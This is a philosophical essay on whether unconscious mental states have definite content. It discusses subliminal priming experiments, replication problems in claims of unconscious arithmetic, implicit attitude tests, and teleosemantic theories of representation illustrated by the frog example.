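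The theory also makes it hard to be wrong about oneself in some familiar ways. Crane and Farkas would call Maja self-deceived if nothing but her admiration for Sofia had convinced her that she wanted to emigrate. On Mendelovici's view, Maja has the desire if she would continue to accept it as her own however long she thought about it. Her reluctance to apply for jobs would then show only that she also has traits that conflict with the desire.

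### Can a conferred content cause anything?

Suppose the man in Freud's example of post-hypnotic suggestion opens a window because of an order he is no longer aware of. The content of the order seems to explain why he opens the window rather than doing something else. Prata, in *A teoria disposicional de Searle e o problema da causação mental inconsciente*, argues that Searle cannot allow for this. Searle denies that aspects exist in objective phenomena such as brain activity, and Prata thinks this is incompatible with unconscious mental states being causes. The man's brain state could still cause him to open the window, but its content would play no part in causing him to do so.

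Kriegel faces a similar problem, because the thoughts of a hypothetical observer cannot move anyone's arm. Comparing contents to the value of money might help. A banknote has value only because people treat it as valuable, yet its value explains why a baker accepts it for bread. But the baker actually thinks the note is valuable and acts on that thought, whereas nobody need have the thoughts that Kriegel's observer would have.

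He could reply that the observer would attribute the order to the man because of something that is really in the man. When we say that a glass broke because it was fragile, we mean that it had some structure that made it break easily. In the same way, "he was carrying out the order" could explain the man's action by indicating that some structure in him made him carry it out. This explains the action, but the structure is what causes it, and would do so whatever an observer would think. If two ideal observers would attribute different contents to the man, the same structure could support both attributions, so knowing exactly what caused his action might not tell us which observer was right.

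Mendelovici accepts much of this. She thinks that beliefs have little psychological reality and that internal states without content may be largely responsible for behaviour. For her, beliefs matter mainly because we use them to judge whether people are rational. An argument in *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States* (2019) might help her (a subdoxastic state is one, such as our supposed knowledge of grammar, that falls short of belief). It concerns a man who is disposed to judge that a certain principle of grammar is true, and who believes that if it is true, Chomsky is mistaken. But he isn't disposed to conclude that Chomsky is mistaken. This seems irrational, and according to the argument, it is irrational because he already believes the principle. If so, he has a belief that others can criticise him for ignoring, even though it does not affect his reasoning as beliefs usually do.

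But we also care about which beliefs people act on. Suppose Maja believes that hospitals abroad have more money, but applies for a job at one only to impress Sofia. Her belief would have been a good reason to apply, but it was not the reason she acted on. We normally draw this distinction by asking what led her to apply. If the contents that people ascribe to themselves have no effects, Mendelovici needs another way to draw it.

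### Pains that nobody feels

Coleman thinks we can avoid these problems only by accepting that unconscious states have qualities of their own. He combines three claims from different traditions: that the mind is essentially a matter of content, that content comes from the qualities we know from conscious experience, and that some of the mind is unconscious. He concludes that the same qualities can occur unconsciously. An unconscious thought could then play a part in someone's reasoning because of its content, just as a conscious thought does.

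An unfelt pain sounds like a contradiction. In *Qualities and Consciousness*, Rosenthal says that most people now consider consciousness an essential part of every quality of this kind, though he rejects that view himself. Charles Siewert, for example, argues that experiences of yellow and blue differ in how things look to someone, so states the person was unaware of could not differ in this way. Coleman replies that how yellow looks to someone involves both a quality and her awareness of it, and that the quality might remain without the awareness. He compares this to a reel of film, which has its colours even when the projector is off.

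This reply makes the idea of unconscious qualities intelligible, but it gives no reason to believe in them. *Hidden Qualia* similarly argues only that we should not rule out qualities we can't discover by introspection. Coleman also needs to explain what awareness adds. Mihálik (2020), in *Panqualityism, Awareness and the Explanatory Gap*, discusses David Chalmers's objection that Coleman's wider theory cannot account for what it is like to be aware of a quality.

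Coleman (2024), in *An Argument for Unconscious Mental Qualities*, looks for evidence in restless legs syndrome. People with the syndrome get a creeping or tingling feeling in their legs, which builds up until they move. Their legs also move during dreamless sleep, when they presumably feel nothing, and researchers assume that the same brain condition causes both kinds of movement. Coleman argues that if this condition can move the legs without any feeling during sleep, it can do the same when the person is awake, and the feeling then contributes nothing to the movement. He finds this incredible, since patients say that they move because of the feeling and even the diagnostic criteria mention it as a cause. He concludes that the creeping quality is part of the brain condition and is present during sleep, although the sleeper doesn't feel it.

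But the same condition could cause movement in two ways. It might move a sleeper's legs directly, but in someone awake produce a feeling that makes her get up and walk around, which sleepers don't do. Coleman rejects proposals of this kind because he thinks they abandon the researchers' hypothesis that the syndrome has a single basis. However, researchers can accept that hypothesis without supposing that the shared basis is enough on its own to cause every movement. If it isn't, the feeling may help cause movement during the day even if no unfelt version of it exists at night.

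Coleman (2025), in *Mental imagery and unconscious mental qualities*, makes a similar case about people who say they have no mental images. Many of them can do tasks for which other people use images, so images may seem to make no difference to performance. Coleman proposes that people without conscious images use unconscious ones with the same kinds of quality. Imagery would then have a role in both groups, but the two groups could also be using different methods. One person might count the windows in her house by picturing each room, and another by recalling facts about the rooms. If the second method worked, that would not show that the first person's images were useless.

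If Coleman is right, unconscious content can be as definite as conscious content. An analyst who correctly described a patient's unconscious wish would be describing something already there. If two interpretations fitted the patient's behaviour equally well, the quality of the wish could make one of them correct, even if nobody found out which. This would give the standard view an explanation of where unconscious content comes from. But a creeping sensation has little in common with a wish to marry someone. An unconscious quality could settle what Elisabeth wanted only if it distinguished wanting her brother-in-law from wanting a man like him, and philosophers dispute whether even conscious thoughts have qualities that specific.

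Coleman's theory also suits events better than standing states. An unconscious longing and its quality might come and go over the course of a day. But a person cannot have a separate quality for each of her infinitely many beliefs about whole numbers, so she must be merely ready to form most of them. Coleman would then need to say which beliefs she really has while she isn't thinking about them, a question much like the one that troubled defenders of core beliefs.

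Crane cannot easily accept any of these accounts. He thinks a worldview has content before anyone interprets it, which conflicts with Kriegel and Mendelovici, and that beliefs have no phenomenal character, which conflicts with Coleman. He also rejected Searle's account in 2017 because he thought it did away with unconscious mental states. The worldview must therefore get its content from something other than consciousness, and the obvious candidate is the function he assigns to it.

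## What do experiments show about the content of unconscious perception and implicit attitudes?

Crane and Farkas's argument concerns standing states, such as Maja's wish to live abroad. When a number appears too briefly for someone to notice it, the brain processes it unconsciously in a fraction of a second. Studying that process cannot show whether Maja's wish was definite before her friends asked about it. Experiments on perception without awareness test only a wider thesis, that unconscious content of every kind is less definite than conscious content. They are well suited to this because the experimenter knows exactly what was on the screen and can change it one digit at a time.

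Few psychologists still doubt that people can perceive things without awareness. Kihlstrom (2018) writes in *The Unconscious* that they now argue mainly about how far unconscious processing goes.

### "Six", "more than five" or "press right"?

In the experiment that Dehaene, Naccache and Le Clec'H (1998) described in *Imaging unconscious semantic priming*, participants pressed a left-hand key when they saw a number below 5 and a right-hand key when they saw a number above it. Just before each visible number, another number, called the prime, appeared for a few hundredths of a second between two meaningless patterns that masked it. For example, a participant shown a 6 and then a 9 would see the patterns and the 9 but not the 6. Dehaene (2003) reports in *The neural bases of subliminal priming* that people answered 24 milliseconds faster when the prime and the visible number required the same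 key than when they required different ones. Brain recordings showed that the motor cortex had begun to prepare the hand that would have been correct for the prime.

We could say that Nadia's brain registered "six", "more than five" or just "press right". Each report explains the 24 milliseconds.

The content "press right" needs the least processing. The first experiment used only four numbers, 1, 4, 6 and 9, as digits and as words, and each also appeared as a visible number. Nadia would have answered a visible 6 many times, so the digit's shape might have come to trigger a response with her right hand without her brain registering what the digit meant. Richard Abrams and Anthony Greenwald had found something like this with words. Their participants sorted visible words, including "smut" and "bile", into pleasant and unpleasant. The masked word "smile", which is made up of letters from those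 two words, then sped up the response "unpleasant".

Naccache and Dehaene tested this explanation in 2001 by adding numbers that appeared only as primes. Participants never responded to these numbers, so they could not have learned to link them to a key, but the numbers still sped up the matching response. Dehaene adds that the original effect was present in the first block of trials and did not grow with practice, though he also mentions one failed attempt to repeat the result with new primes. In *Long-Term Semantic Memory Versus Contextual Memory in Unconscious Number Processing*, Greenwald, Abrams and colleagues found the effect with two-digit numbers compared with 55, again including primes that participants never had to classify. These results favour the interpretation "more than five" over a learned link between a shape and a key.

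Other results favour "six". People answer a visible 9 faster after a masked 9 than after a masked 6, although both primes are assigned to the same key. The advantage is just as large when the prime is the word "nine", so it does not depend on the shape of the digit. It also shrinks gradually as the prime gets numerically further from the target, so 8 helps more than 7. A brain area involved in calculation responds less when the same quantity is repeated, even if it appears once as a word and once as a digit. Something in Nadia's brain therefore seems to distinguish 6 from 9, at least roughly.

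These three reports could all be correct. One part of her brain may register roughly which number the prime was while another prepares her hand. If we ask what the prime meant to her brain, we may get several definite answers, because we are asking about several states at once.

### Getting ready for the numbers

Wilfried Kunde, Andrea Kiesel and Joachim Hoffmann proposed in 2003 that the masked number gets much less processing than this. On the account in *Mechanisms of subliminal response priming* (Kiesel, Kunde and Hoffmann, 2008), Nadia first prepares "action triggers", the things she expects to answer with each hand, when she hears the instructions and sees the first few numbers. After that, her brain only checks whether each new item looks like one of them. She uses her knowledge that 2 is less than 5 when she prepares the triggers, and doesn't need it again when a 2 flashes up.

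This account also explains why numbers that people never respond to can work as primes. Someone who has to respond to 1 and 4 with her left hand will probably prepare for 2 and 3 too, since they lie in between. But if the only small numbers she responds to are 3 and 4, she has less reason to prepare for 1 and 2. When the researchers tried this, masked 1s and 2s had essentially no effect. That is hard to explain if the brain classifies every unseen number as above or below five, because 1 is as clearly below five as any number they used.

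The effect also depended on notation. Masked number words did not affect people who had responded only to digits, nor did masked digits affect people who had responded only to number words. In another experiment, participants judged whether the objects named by visible words were bigger or smaller than a football. Masked words that participants had not seen visibly had an effect when there were forty visible words but not when there were four, presumably because the larger set prepared people for almost anything.

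If Kiesel and colleagues are right, the report "Nadia unconsciously judged that two is less than five" attributes to the unconscious process a judgement that she made earlier, perhaps consciously. This resembles Crane's imposition claim, since the report puts more into the process than was there. But what was there is still definite, because her brain was ready for certain printed shapes, and we can find out which ones by testing them.

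The account does not explain why a masked 9 helps more than a masked 6 before a visible 9, since both would match a trigger for the right hand. Kiesel and colleagues apply it only to the priming of responses, which leaves room for another process that registers quantity. *Degree and Complexity of Non-conscious Emotional Information Processing* describes a later version in which people can prepare triggers for whole categories, such as "good" and "bad". A masked number might then match a trigger for "more than five", which would make the account hard to distinguish from the one it was meant to replace.

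Some of the remaining uncertainty comes from the choice of stimuli. With single digits, "more than five" and "six, seven, eight or nine" cover the same cases. An experimenter could test which description fits better by presenting a masked 12. Until someone does this with the right controls, the content may just be hard to know rather than indefinite.

The size of the effect is also a poor guide to how definite the content is. An average of 24 milliseconds might mean that the prime made a difference of 24 milliseconds on every trial, or of 120 milliseconds on one trial in five and none on the others. In the second case, Nadia's brain could have registered exactly "six" whenever it registered anything. But the same average could also arise if her brain always registered something vague, such as "a biggish number".

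Unconscious signals are weak and brief, but they can still be precise. In *Three Cognitive Markers of Unconscious Semantic Activation*, Greenwald, Draine and Abrams (1996) found that a masked word affected the next word only if that word followed within about a tenth of a second, and that it left no detectable trace by the next trial. Dehaene describes experiments in which number priming disappeared when the numbers appeared at a moment people did not expect.

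The Paris Brain Institute's *Unconscious under conscious influence* describes experiments that tested more directly whether an unseen word can have one meaning rather than another. People read a word that provided a context, then a masked word with two meanings, as "river" might be followed by "bank" in English. Only the meaning that suited the context affected how people processed a later word. So people can unconsciously read an ambiguous word in one of its two senses, and, as with the action triggers, what they consciously had in mind seems to have helped determine which.

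Even if a masked 6 were represented definitely as "six", we could conclude little from that about how definite beliefs are. Drayson, in *The fragmented mind*, distinguishes between attributing content to a person and attributing it to one of her parts, such as her visual system. When we attribute a belief to a person, we expect it to fit with her other beliefs and to use concepts she has. We need not expect either when we attribute content to a part of her. Sam's opinion of his son was hard to report because it showed in so many ways, some of which conflicted. A masked 6 affects only one key press, so it has little opportunity to produce such conflict.

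### Can people subtract without knowing it?

Unconscious arithmetic would be a better test, because solving 9 − 3 − 4 requires representing three particular numbers and combining them in the right way. Sklar, Levy and colleagues (2012), in *Reading and doing arithmetic nonconsciously*, claimed that people can do this. They showed a sum to one eye and rapidly changing coloured patterns to the other, which kept the sum out of awareness, in some trials for as long as two seconds. Participants then read aloud a visible number, and were faster when it was the answer to the sum.

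The effect appeared with subtraction but not with addition, which is easier. Sklar and colleagues thought that people might have solved the additions early and lost the answers, but shortening the presentations did not produce the effect. They found an effect with simpler sums and a different task. After an unseen 8 + 7, people made mistakes on 3.2 per cent of visible sums with the same answer, such as 9 + 6 = 15, and on 4.4 per cent of those with a different answer.

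They made a similar claim about reading. Three-word phrases that made no sense, such as "I ironed coffee", reached awareness about 19 milliseconds sooner than phrases that did, such as "I ironed clothes". None of the words is odd by itself, so they concluded that the brain had combined the words before the person was aware of any of them.

If these results hold, unconscious content can be quite specific and have something like the structure of a sentence. Suppose the unseen sum is 9 − 3 − 4 and people read either the right answer, 2, or a wrong one, 3. A process that registered only "a small number" would help them read both equally, so a faster response to 2 would suggest that the brain had reached the exact answer.

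But the evidence was weaker than it first looked. Moors and Hesselmann (2017), in *A critical reexamination of doing arithmetic nonconsciously*, reanalysed the same data, allowing for differences between the visible numbers as well as between people, and found less support for the effect. Andrew Karpinski and his colleagues tried to repeat the experiment. Retraction Watch's *Can we do math unconsciously?* (2017) reports that they withdrew the first published version after finding a mistake in the template used to average the data. With the mistake corrected, they found no evidence of unconscious arithmetic. In the version published in 2018, they reported a weak effect for subtraction, and FORRT's *Reading and doing arithmetic nonconsciously* counts this version as a successful replication.

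Shanks (2016), in *Regressive research*, raised a more basic problem with how researchers decide who was unaware. After the main task, Sklar and colleagues showed people the hidden sums again and asked whether the first digit was odd or even. In one experiment, 34 of the 42 participants did better than chance. The researchers excluded the 25 who scored significantly above chance or said they had noticed the sums, and looked for an effect in the remaining 17.

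Scores on an awareness test depend partly on luck. Some people who score at chance saw nothing, while others saw a little and guessed badly. Selecting the low scorers after the fact therefore includes people who had bad luck on the awareness test, and there is no reason to expect them to have had bad luck on the arithmetic too. As a group, the low scorers will tend to look unaware and still show some of the effect found in the whole group. Statisticians call this regression to the mean.

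Shanks calculates how large the resulting effect should be. With both scores measured in standard deviations from the whole group's average, the selected people's expected arithmetic score is their awareness score multiplied by the correlation between the two. The correlation was 0.198 and their awareness score was −0.785, so their expected arithmetic score is −0.155. They should therefore show almost as much priming as everyone else, about 7 milliseconds instead of 11. They showed about 15, but with so few people the margin of error just includes 7.

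He also checked his explanation against another experiment, in which people learned to find a letter in repeated patterns. Fourteen of the 40 participants scored at or below chance on the first half of a test of what they knew. On the second half, nine of those 14 did better and two did worse. At least some of those who had seemed unaware had probably been unlucky on the first half.

As a second argument, Sklar and colleagues estimated how large the effect would be in someone whose awareness score was exactly at chance, and again got about 15 milliseconds. But they made the estimate using the participants they had already selected, so it has the same problem.

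Shanks argues that the participants' results could have occurred even if priming required awareness, though he doesn't claim to have shown that they were aware of the sums. He recommends using one half of an awareness test to select unaware participants and the other half to check that they are unaware, or, better, making the stimuli so hard to see that nobody has to be excluded.

Later findings are mixed. In *No evidence for unconscious initiation and following of arithmetic rules*, Tal and Mudrik ran two large experiments to test a separate 2012 finding that people can follow invisible instructions to do arithmetic, and found no such effect. Tal and Mudrik (2024) also point out that larger studies failed to replicate an earlier finding that people unconsciously notice when an object does not belong in a scene. By contrast, *Unconscious Integration of Categorical Relationship of Two Subliminal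 Numbers* reports that people unconsciously register whether two masked numbers fall on the same side of 5. Handschack, Rothkirch and colleagues (2023), in *No effect of attentional modulation by spatial cueing*, describe results from studies that hide stimuli with flashing patterns as "strikingly heterogeneous".

A failure to find unconscious arithmetic would not support Crane's wider thesis either. Even if Nadia's brain cannot subtract 3 from 9 while she is unaware of the sum, it may still have registered each digit exactly.

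### Pictures that people say they did not see

Researchers have also looked for traces of unseen stimuli in brain activity. In *Informative neural representations of unseen contents*, Ning Mei, Roberto Santana and David Soto (2022) scanned people while briefly showing them masked pictures of living and non-living things. After each picture, participants said which kind it was and how well they had seen it. The researchers then trained a computer program, called a classifier, to identify the kind of picture from the scans. The classifier did better than chance even when people said they had seen nothing. In some brain areas, a classifier trained on pictures people had seen also worked on pictures they had not seen.

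That last result fits the standard view that seen and unseen pictures can produce states with the same kind of content. If unseen pictures left traces of a completely different kind, we would not expect a classifier trained on seen pictures to work on unseen ones.

We cannot tell from the classifier's output how definite the unseen content was, though, because the researchers gave the classifier only two labels, "living" and "non-living". It would have output "living" whether the brain had registered "rabbit" or just "something with fur and curves". A classifier's lower accuracy with unseen pictures doesn't show that their content is vaguer either, since a faint but exact trace is also harder to classify. Shanks's warning applies here too, because the researchers relied on people's own reports to pick out the unseen trials. On some of those trials, people may have glimpsed the picture and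 said they had not.

Mei and colleagues ran a comparable test on artificial neural networks that had learned to sort pictures. When they added enough noise to reduce a network's answers to chance, a classifier could sometimes still recover the picture's category from activity inside the network. So a system can contain information about a picture that its answers don't reflect, which makes it harder to infer what people registered from what they can report.

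### What is an implicit attitude an attitude to?

Implicit attitudes are closer to what Crane and Farkas write about, since they are supposed to last for months or years. The term covers likes, dislikes and stereotypes that psychologists measure without asking people about them. The best-known measure is the Implicit Association Test, which Greenwald and two colleagues introduced in 1998. If Juliet took it, she would use two keys to sort faces and words as fast as she could. In one round, white faces would share a key with pleasant words and Black faces with unpleasant ones. In another, the pairing would be reversed. If she were faster in the first round, psychologists would say she had an implicit preference for white people.

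On the traditional account, such a preference is an association. Thinking of one thing brings another to mind, as salt may make someone think of pepper. An association is not true or false, so it has no propositional content. If Juliet only associates Black people with unpleasant things, then anyone who says that she unconsciously *believes* that Black people are worse is treating a link between two ideas as a claim about the world.

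Eric Mandelbaum argued in 2016 that implicit attitudes have propositional structure. Part of his evidence comes from experiments in which people learn who likes whom. Suppose you dislike Karl and then find out that Karl dislikes Peter. On indirect measures, people in your position can come to like Peter better, as if they had reasoned that an enemy's enemy is a friend. If they merely associated Peter with Karl and with dislike, they should come to dislike Peter instead. The result seems to require a representation of who dislikes whom.

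Replying to earlier versions of this view, Neil Levy argued in 2015 that implicit attitudes respond to reasons too unevenly to be beliefs. He calls them "patchy endorsements". They have some propositional structure and take part in some inferences, but in too few for them to be beliefs. A 2006 experiment by Aiden Gregg, Beate Seibt and Mahzarin Banaji shows this kind of unevenness. People who were asked to suppose that one imaginary tribe was good and another bad quickly acquired an implicit preference for the first. When they then learned that the reverse was true, they changed what they said about the tribes, but their implicit preference changed much less.

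On Levy's account, an implicit attitude could still have definite content. The content might be exactly "the first tribe is good", stored in a state that corrections don't change. In the same way, Sam could have had a definite sentence in his head that did only part of what a belief does. But some philosophers think a state gets its content partly from the inferences it takes part in. If they are right, a state that takes part in only some of the inferences a belief would may not fit any simple sentence well. Whether patchiness affects content therefore depends on which theory of content is correct, and experiments with imaginary tribes cannot settle that.

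Drayson describes a refinement of the idea that Juliet's beliefs are fragmented. Some philosophers say that a person may believe something for one purpose and not for another. For the purpose of answering questions, Juliet might believe that the races are equally intelligent, while for the purpose of deciding whom to call on in class, she might believe the opposite. Each of these reports could be definite and true. But neither has the simple form "Juliet believes that p", which fits her only partly. They supply the longer description that the simple form leaves out.

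### Are implicit attitudes unconscious?

Many psychologists used to assume that people are unaware of their implicit attitudes. Adam Hahn and colleagues tested this in *Awareness of Implicit Attitudes* (2014) by asking people to predict their own results on five Implicit Association Tests about different social groups. The predictions were fairly accurate, although people's openly stated attitudes matched their results only weakly. The predictions were also more accurate than they would have been if people had relied only on their guesses about other people's results.

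Juliet could probably say in advance that she would be faster when white faces and pleasant words shared a key. This would not make her attitude conscious in Crane's sense, since he thinks a belief is unconscious even if its owner knows she has it. Her prediction also would not show how definite the attitude is. She might base it on a slight unease she notices when she looks at certain faces, and we can notice unease without knowing what it is about.

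We could not tell from her test score what her attitude is about either. In 2006, Eric Luis Uhlmann, Victoria Brescoll and Elizabeth Levy Paluck taught people to associate an invented group with words such as "oppressed", and found that this made their scores for the group more negative. A person may therefore get the same score because she thinks badly of a group or because she thinks others have treated it badly. These are different attitudes, and either could be perfectly definite. The test does not distinguish them because it records only how quickly people press keys.

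The scores are also unstable. In a 2020 review, Greenwald and Calvin Lai put the average correlation between two sittings of the test at about 0.5. This instability may come from measurement error rather than the lack of a settled attitude. If Juliet took the test on fifty days and we averaged her scores for the odd and even days separately, random errors would largely cancel out. Two similar averages would suggest that she has a fairly stable tendency and that a single test measures it badly.

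But averaging would hide any changes that were not random. Jason Mitchell, Brian Nosek and Banaji showed in 2003 how large such changes can be, using the names of well-liked Black athletes and disliked white politicians. People showed a preference for the white politicians when they sorted the names by race, but for the athletes when they sorted the same names by occupation. Asking which result reveals what people *really* felt about these men is like asking whether Sam's opinion of his son's paintings is the one he has in the studio or the one he has at his desk. Here, though, we can describe the conflict more exactly. People liked these athletes as athletes and responded less warmly to the same men when they had to attend to race. Even if both reactions were entirely definite, a report that leaves out how people were sorting the names will be wrong about one of them.

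## What fixes the content attributed to activity in the brain?

In one picture of a domino, shading makes some of the spots look like hollows and others like bumps. If you turn the picture upside down, the hollows look like bumps and the bumps like hollows. In *Making Up the Mind* (2007), the neuroscientist Chris Frith explained this effect by noting that sunlight comes from above, so hollows are dark at the top and light at the bottom. He wrote that the brain has a simple rule about this "built into its wiring" and uses it to decide which spots are hollow.

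People who look at the domino aren't aware of following a rule. Frith attributes the rule to the brain, much as psychologists attribute "six" or "more than five" to Nadia's brain. When we disagree about what Maja wants, we can ask her and see how her answer fits with the rest of her life. We can't ask part of a brain, so something else has to make one description of its content better than another.

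### Can a brain use a rule?

The neuroscientist Max Bennett and the philosopher Peter Hacker think that explanations like Frith's make no sense. In *Philosophical Foundations of Neuroscience* (2003), they argued that only a whole human being or animal can perceive, think or decide. Saying that a brain does these things is what they call the "mereological fallacy", ascribing to a part what can be true only of the whole. They follow Ludwig Wittgenstein, who wrote that only a living human being, or something that behaves like one, can see or be conscious. On their view, no experiment could show that the brain decides anything, because the claim conflicts with what "decide" means.

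Crane replies that parts often share properties with wholes. A person has a weight, and so does her brain. Any fallacy must therefore concern mental words in particular. But people often stretch words to cover new cases. A child who asks whether people can fly may be told that they can't, because they have no wings. Yet people fly to Turin, and nobody thinks "fly" has changed its meaning. Neuroscientists may have stretched "decide" in a similar way.

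Dennett replies that neuroscientists attribute only "an attenuated sort of belief" to parts of the brain. A young child can sort of believe that her father is a doctor without fully understanding what a doctor is. In the same way, Dennett says, part of a brain can sort of believe there is an open door ahead. He thinks we need such attenuated beliefs to explain how a whole person with beliefs can consist of mechanical parts.

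These replies show that neuroscientists are free to give old words new uses, but not that they have given "uses a rule" a clear new use. It is easy to tell whether a passenger has flown to Turin, but less obvious what we should look for in a brain to tell whether it uses Frith's rule or merely behaves as if it did.

### Following a rule and obeying a law

Crane explains the new use with the idea of a model, which he also applies to reports of belief. The theorist pairs brain states with contents. Suppose one state of the visual system occurs when a spot is dark at the top, and a later state occurs when the person sees the spot as hollow. The theorist pairs the first state with "this spot is dark at the top" and the second with "this spot is hollow". The change from the first state to the second then resembles an inference that has Frith's rule as a premise, even if nothing in the brain is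 a sentence.

But we could, in the same way, pair one state of a kettle with "this water is at 100 degrees" and the next with "this water is boiling", and say that the kettle had inferred the second from the first. The kettle only obeys a law of nature. Crane asks what distinguishes modelling a process as an inference from treating it as one that obeys a law.

Crane's example is the Kanizsa triangle, in which people see a white triangle covering parts of three black circles, though nobody has drawn a triangle. Some psychologists say that the visual system assumes that one object is in front of others. We could also say that it simply produces triangles from such pictures, by a law about how things look. Crane mentions a reason to prefer the second description. An inference should respond to further information, but the triangle doesn't go away when you find out that it isn't there. He leaves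 the question open and says that the answer depends on the details of each case.

Knoll proposes a similar test in *The Explanatory Role of Intentional Content in Cognitive Science*. He argues that we need to identify the states of a process by their content if the process is open to "isotropic" revision, which roughly means that information of any kind could in principle change its result. He thinks that even a fairly specialised system, such as the one that processes speech sounds, can pass this test.

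Frith's rule seems to fail this test, since people who know that the domino is flat still see hollows and bumps. But a process can be unaffected by what a person believes and still respond to other information. Suppose we added a lamp to the picture, below the domino, and this made the spots that had looked hollow look like bumps. The visual system would then be combining information about the lamp with information about the shading. That is much closer to an inference than a fixed link between "dark at the top" and "hollow" would be.

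Experiments could also help show which rule the visual system uses. "Light comes from above" and "things that are dark at the top are hollow" predict the same thing about the domino, but only the first is about where shadows fall. The meaning of "above" could be tested too, because the sky and the top of someone's head are in the same direction when she stands but not when she lies on her side. If her visual system takes "above" to mean the direction of the top of her head, then Frith's sentence about the sun explains why the rule is useful, but the rule itself isn't about the sun or the sky. Until someone does the experiment, the content of the rule is hard to know rather than indefinite.

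The visual system also differs from the kettle in that it can apparently make mistakes. A hollow lit from below may look like a bump, whereas a kettle that boils at 90 degrees on a mountain has not made a mistake about anything. To say that the visual system has made a mistake, we need to know what it was supposed to do, and many philosophers have tried to explain this in terms of biological functions.

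### Fly, food or small dark moving thing?

Philosophers usually discuss these theories using the example of a frog, which comes from work that Jerome Lettvin and his colleagues published in 1959. When a fly passes, certain cells in the frog's visual system become active and the frog shoots out its tongue. Egan (2020), in *Content is pragmatic*, lists three contents that philosophers have attributed to this activity. Kim Sterelny said that it represents a fly, Ruth Millikan that it represents frog food, and Karen Neander that it represents a small dark moving thing.

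These are usually the same thing in the frog's pond, but whether the frog is right can depend on which of the three contents we attribute to it. The table shows this for four things that might pass by.

| What passes | "Fly" | "Food" | "Small dark moving thing" |
|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary fly | right | right | right |
| A nutritious beetle | wrong | right | right |
| A poisonous fly | right | wrong | right |
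| A lead pellet | wrong | wrong | right |

If all four are small, dark and moving, the cells become active and the frog's tongue comes out every time, so we can't tell from its behaviour towards them which column is correct.

A close correlation isn't always a good guide to what something represents, so the content of the activity may not be the property that correlates with it most closely, presumably "small dark moving thing". A smoke alarm in a small kitchen may go off much more often for toast than for fires, but it is still a fire alarm because people installed it to warn them of fires. Millikan and Neander apply the same idea to animals, with natural selection in place of the installers. Philosophers call such theories teleosemantics.

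Millikan looks at the parts of the frog that use the activity. Catching small dark things helped the frog's ancestors survive only when those things were food, so the activity has to indicate food for those parts to do their job. Neander looks instead at the part that does the detecting, whose job is to respond to certain things. It can respond to food only by responding to how food looks and moves.

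Egan describes the evidence from toads that Neander gave for her view in 2017. When a toad snaps at prey, certain cells in a visual area of its brain, called T5-2 cells, respond to shapes that move like worms. They also respond to inedible things that look like a moving worm, but not to food that doesn't. Neander concluded that the cells represent a moving wormlike stimulus at a particular place. This describes what the cells respond to better than "toad food" does, but it implies that a toad snapping at a strip of cardboard that moves like a worm hasn't misperceived anything.

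Nicholas Shea gave another answer in *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018). First, we identify a task the animal performs. The task must be an outcome that the animal achieves from a range of starting points and in a range of conditions, and that evolution, learning or the animal's own survival has helped to maintain. The frog's task is getting food. Second, we look for the correlations the frog exploits to get food. Third, if there are several, we choose the one that explains the frog's success most directly. The correlation with small dark things explains it only if we add that such things are usually nutritious. The correlation with nutritious flying objects needs no such addition, so Shea concludes that the activity represents a nutritious flying object.

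Egan objects to the third step. All three correlations are objective, and she thinks the frog exploits them equally. The explanation that mentions nutrition is simpler only because we have already described the frog's task as getting nutrients. In her view, a preference for simple explanations is a fact about us, and a theory of what the frog represents shouldn't depend on it. Shea answers that he is relying on real causal relations, which other sciences also take for granted.

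I think Shea can at least exclude "fly". Frogs that caught poisonous flies did not leave more descendants than frogs that caught nothing, whereas frogs that caught nutritious beetles probably did. So a frog's reproductive success depended on whether the things it caught were food, not on whether they were flies. This is a fact about frogs and doesn't depend on which descriptions we find simple. Success also depended on whether the things were small, dark and moving, because otherwise the cells would not have responded to them. This leaves "food" and "small, dark, moving thing" as candidates, and it isn't clear that Millikan and Neander disagree about anything in the frog. Both could accept that the cells respond to small, dark, moving things, and that responding to them has brought frogs food. They disagree about which of these facts determines what the activity "represents".

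If nothing settles that question, the frog's case is one of partial fit, because a full description of the frog would mention both facts. Shea accepts that his own theory also leaves a little indeterminacy. He describes a simple robot that moves along a line until it reaches a power source. One of its internal states correlates with both the location of the power source and the location of a place worth reaching. The two locations could differ for a more complicated robot, but for this one they never do, and Shea thinks there is no fact about which of them the state represents. He adds that our words for such a content may be only approximate, however carefully we choose them.

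Teleosemantics also has the odd consequence that two identical brains can represent different things. Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and, by chance, producing an exact copy of a person. On theories like Millikan's, this "Swampman" has no thoughts about anything, because no part of him is a product of natural selection. On Shea's theory, learning can fix content as well as evolution, so Swampman's states can start to represent things once he interacts with the world, which Egan counts as an advantage. But even on Shea's theory, a neuroscientist who could examine every cell in a brain would still need to learn about its past to know what any of them represented.

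Crane says the function of the worldview is to represent the world as it is. The frog's visual system arguably has that function too, but to know whether it represents food or small dark things, we need a much more detailed account of its function. Crane does not give such an account for the worldview.

### Egan's alternative

In her book *Deflating Mental Representation* (2025), Egan argues that philosophers should stop looking for a relation between the frog's cells and the thing they represent. Her summary of the book, *Brains Blog precis of Deflating Mental Representation*, makes three claims. Calling a state of the mind or brain a representation does not presuppose any special relation between it and what it is about. The same kind of state could have had a different content or none. And whenever we attribute a content to a state, we are giving an informal description, which she calls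 a gloss, for some practical purpose.

Egan thinks that some of what neuroscientists describe is really in the brain. A theory of vision might describe part of the visual system as taking in the intensity of light at each point in an image and working out how quickly it changes from one point to the next. Sharp changes often mark the edges of objects. Egan accepts that the brain really has structures whose activity depends on one another in this way. The theory also has to include the fact that, in the places where people live, certain activity usually occurs when there is an edge in front of them. She thinks these facts are enough to explain how people see edges, and that saying the activity represents an edge is a convenient way to remind us of these facts.

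When a reader of the summary asked how theorists choose between correlations, Egan used the frog as an example. Someone who studies the frog's place in its environment may say that the activity in its brain means "fly". Someone interested in how the activity helps the frog survive may say "food", and someone who wants to know how the mechanism works may say "small dark moving thing". Which answer is correct depends on what we are trying to explain. The reader replied that if purposes matter this much, they also influence what we count as a "prey-catching mechanism", so the theory is no more neutral than the gloss. Egan answered that the ability we want to explain may involve representation even though our explanation of it does not. This seems right to me.

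Shea had anticipated an objection like Egan's, and said that anyone who accepts his facts about functions and correlations has already accepted that there are representations, and can only disagree about the word. Egan denies that the dispute is only verbal, because she thinks the facts explain the frog's success without any mention of content. But in the frog's case, I find it hard to see what they disagree about besides the word. They both think that the cells correlate with all three kinds of thing and that the movement of the frog's tongue depends on them.

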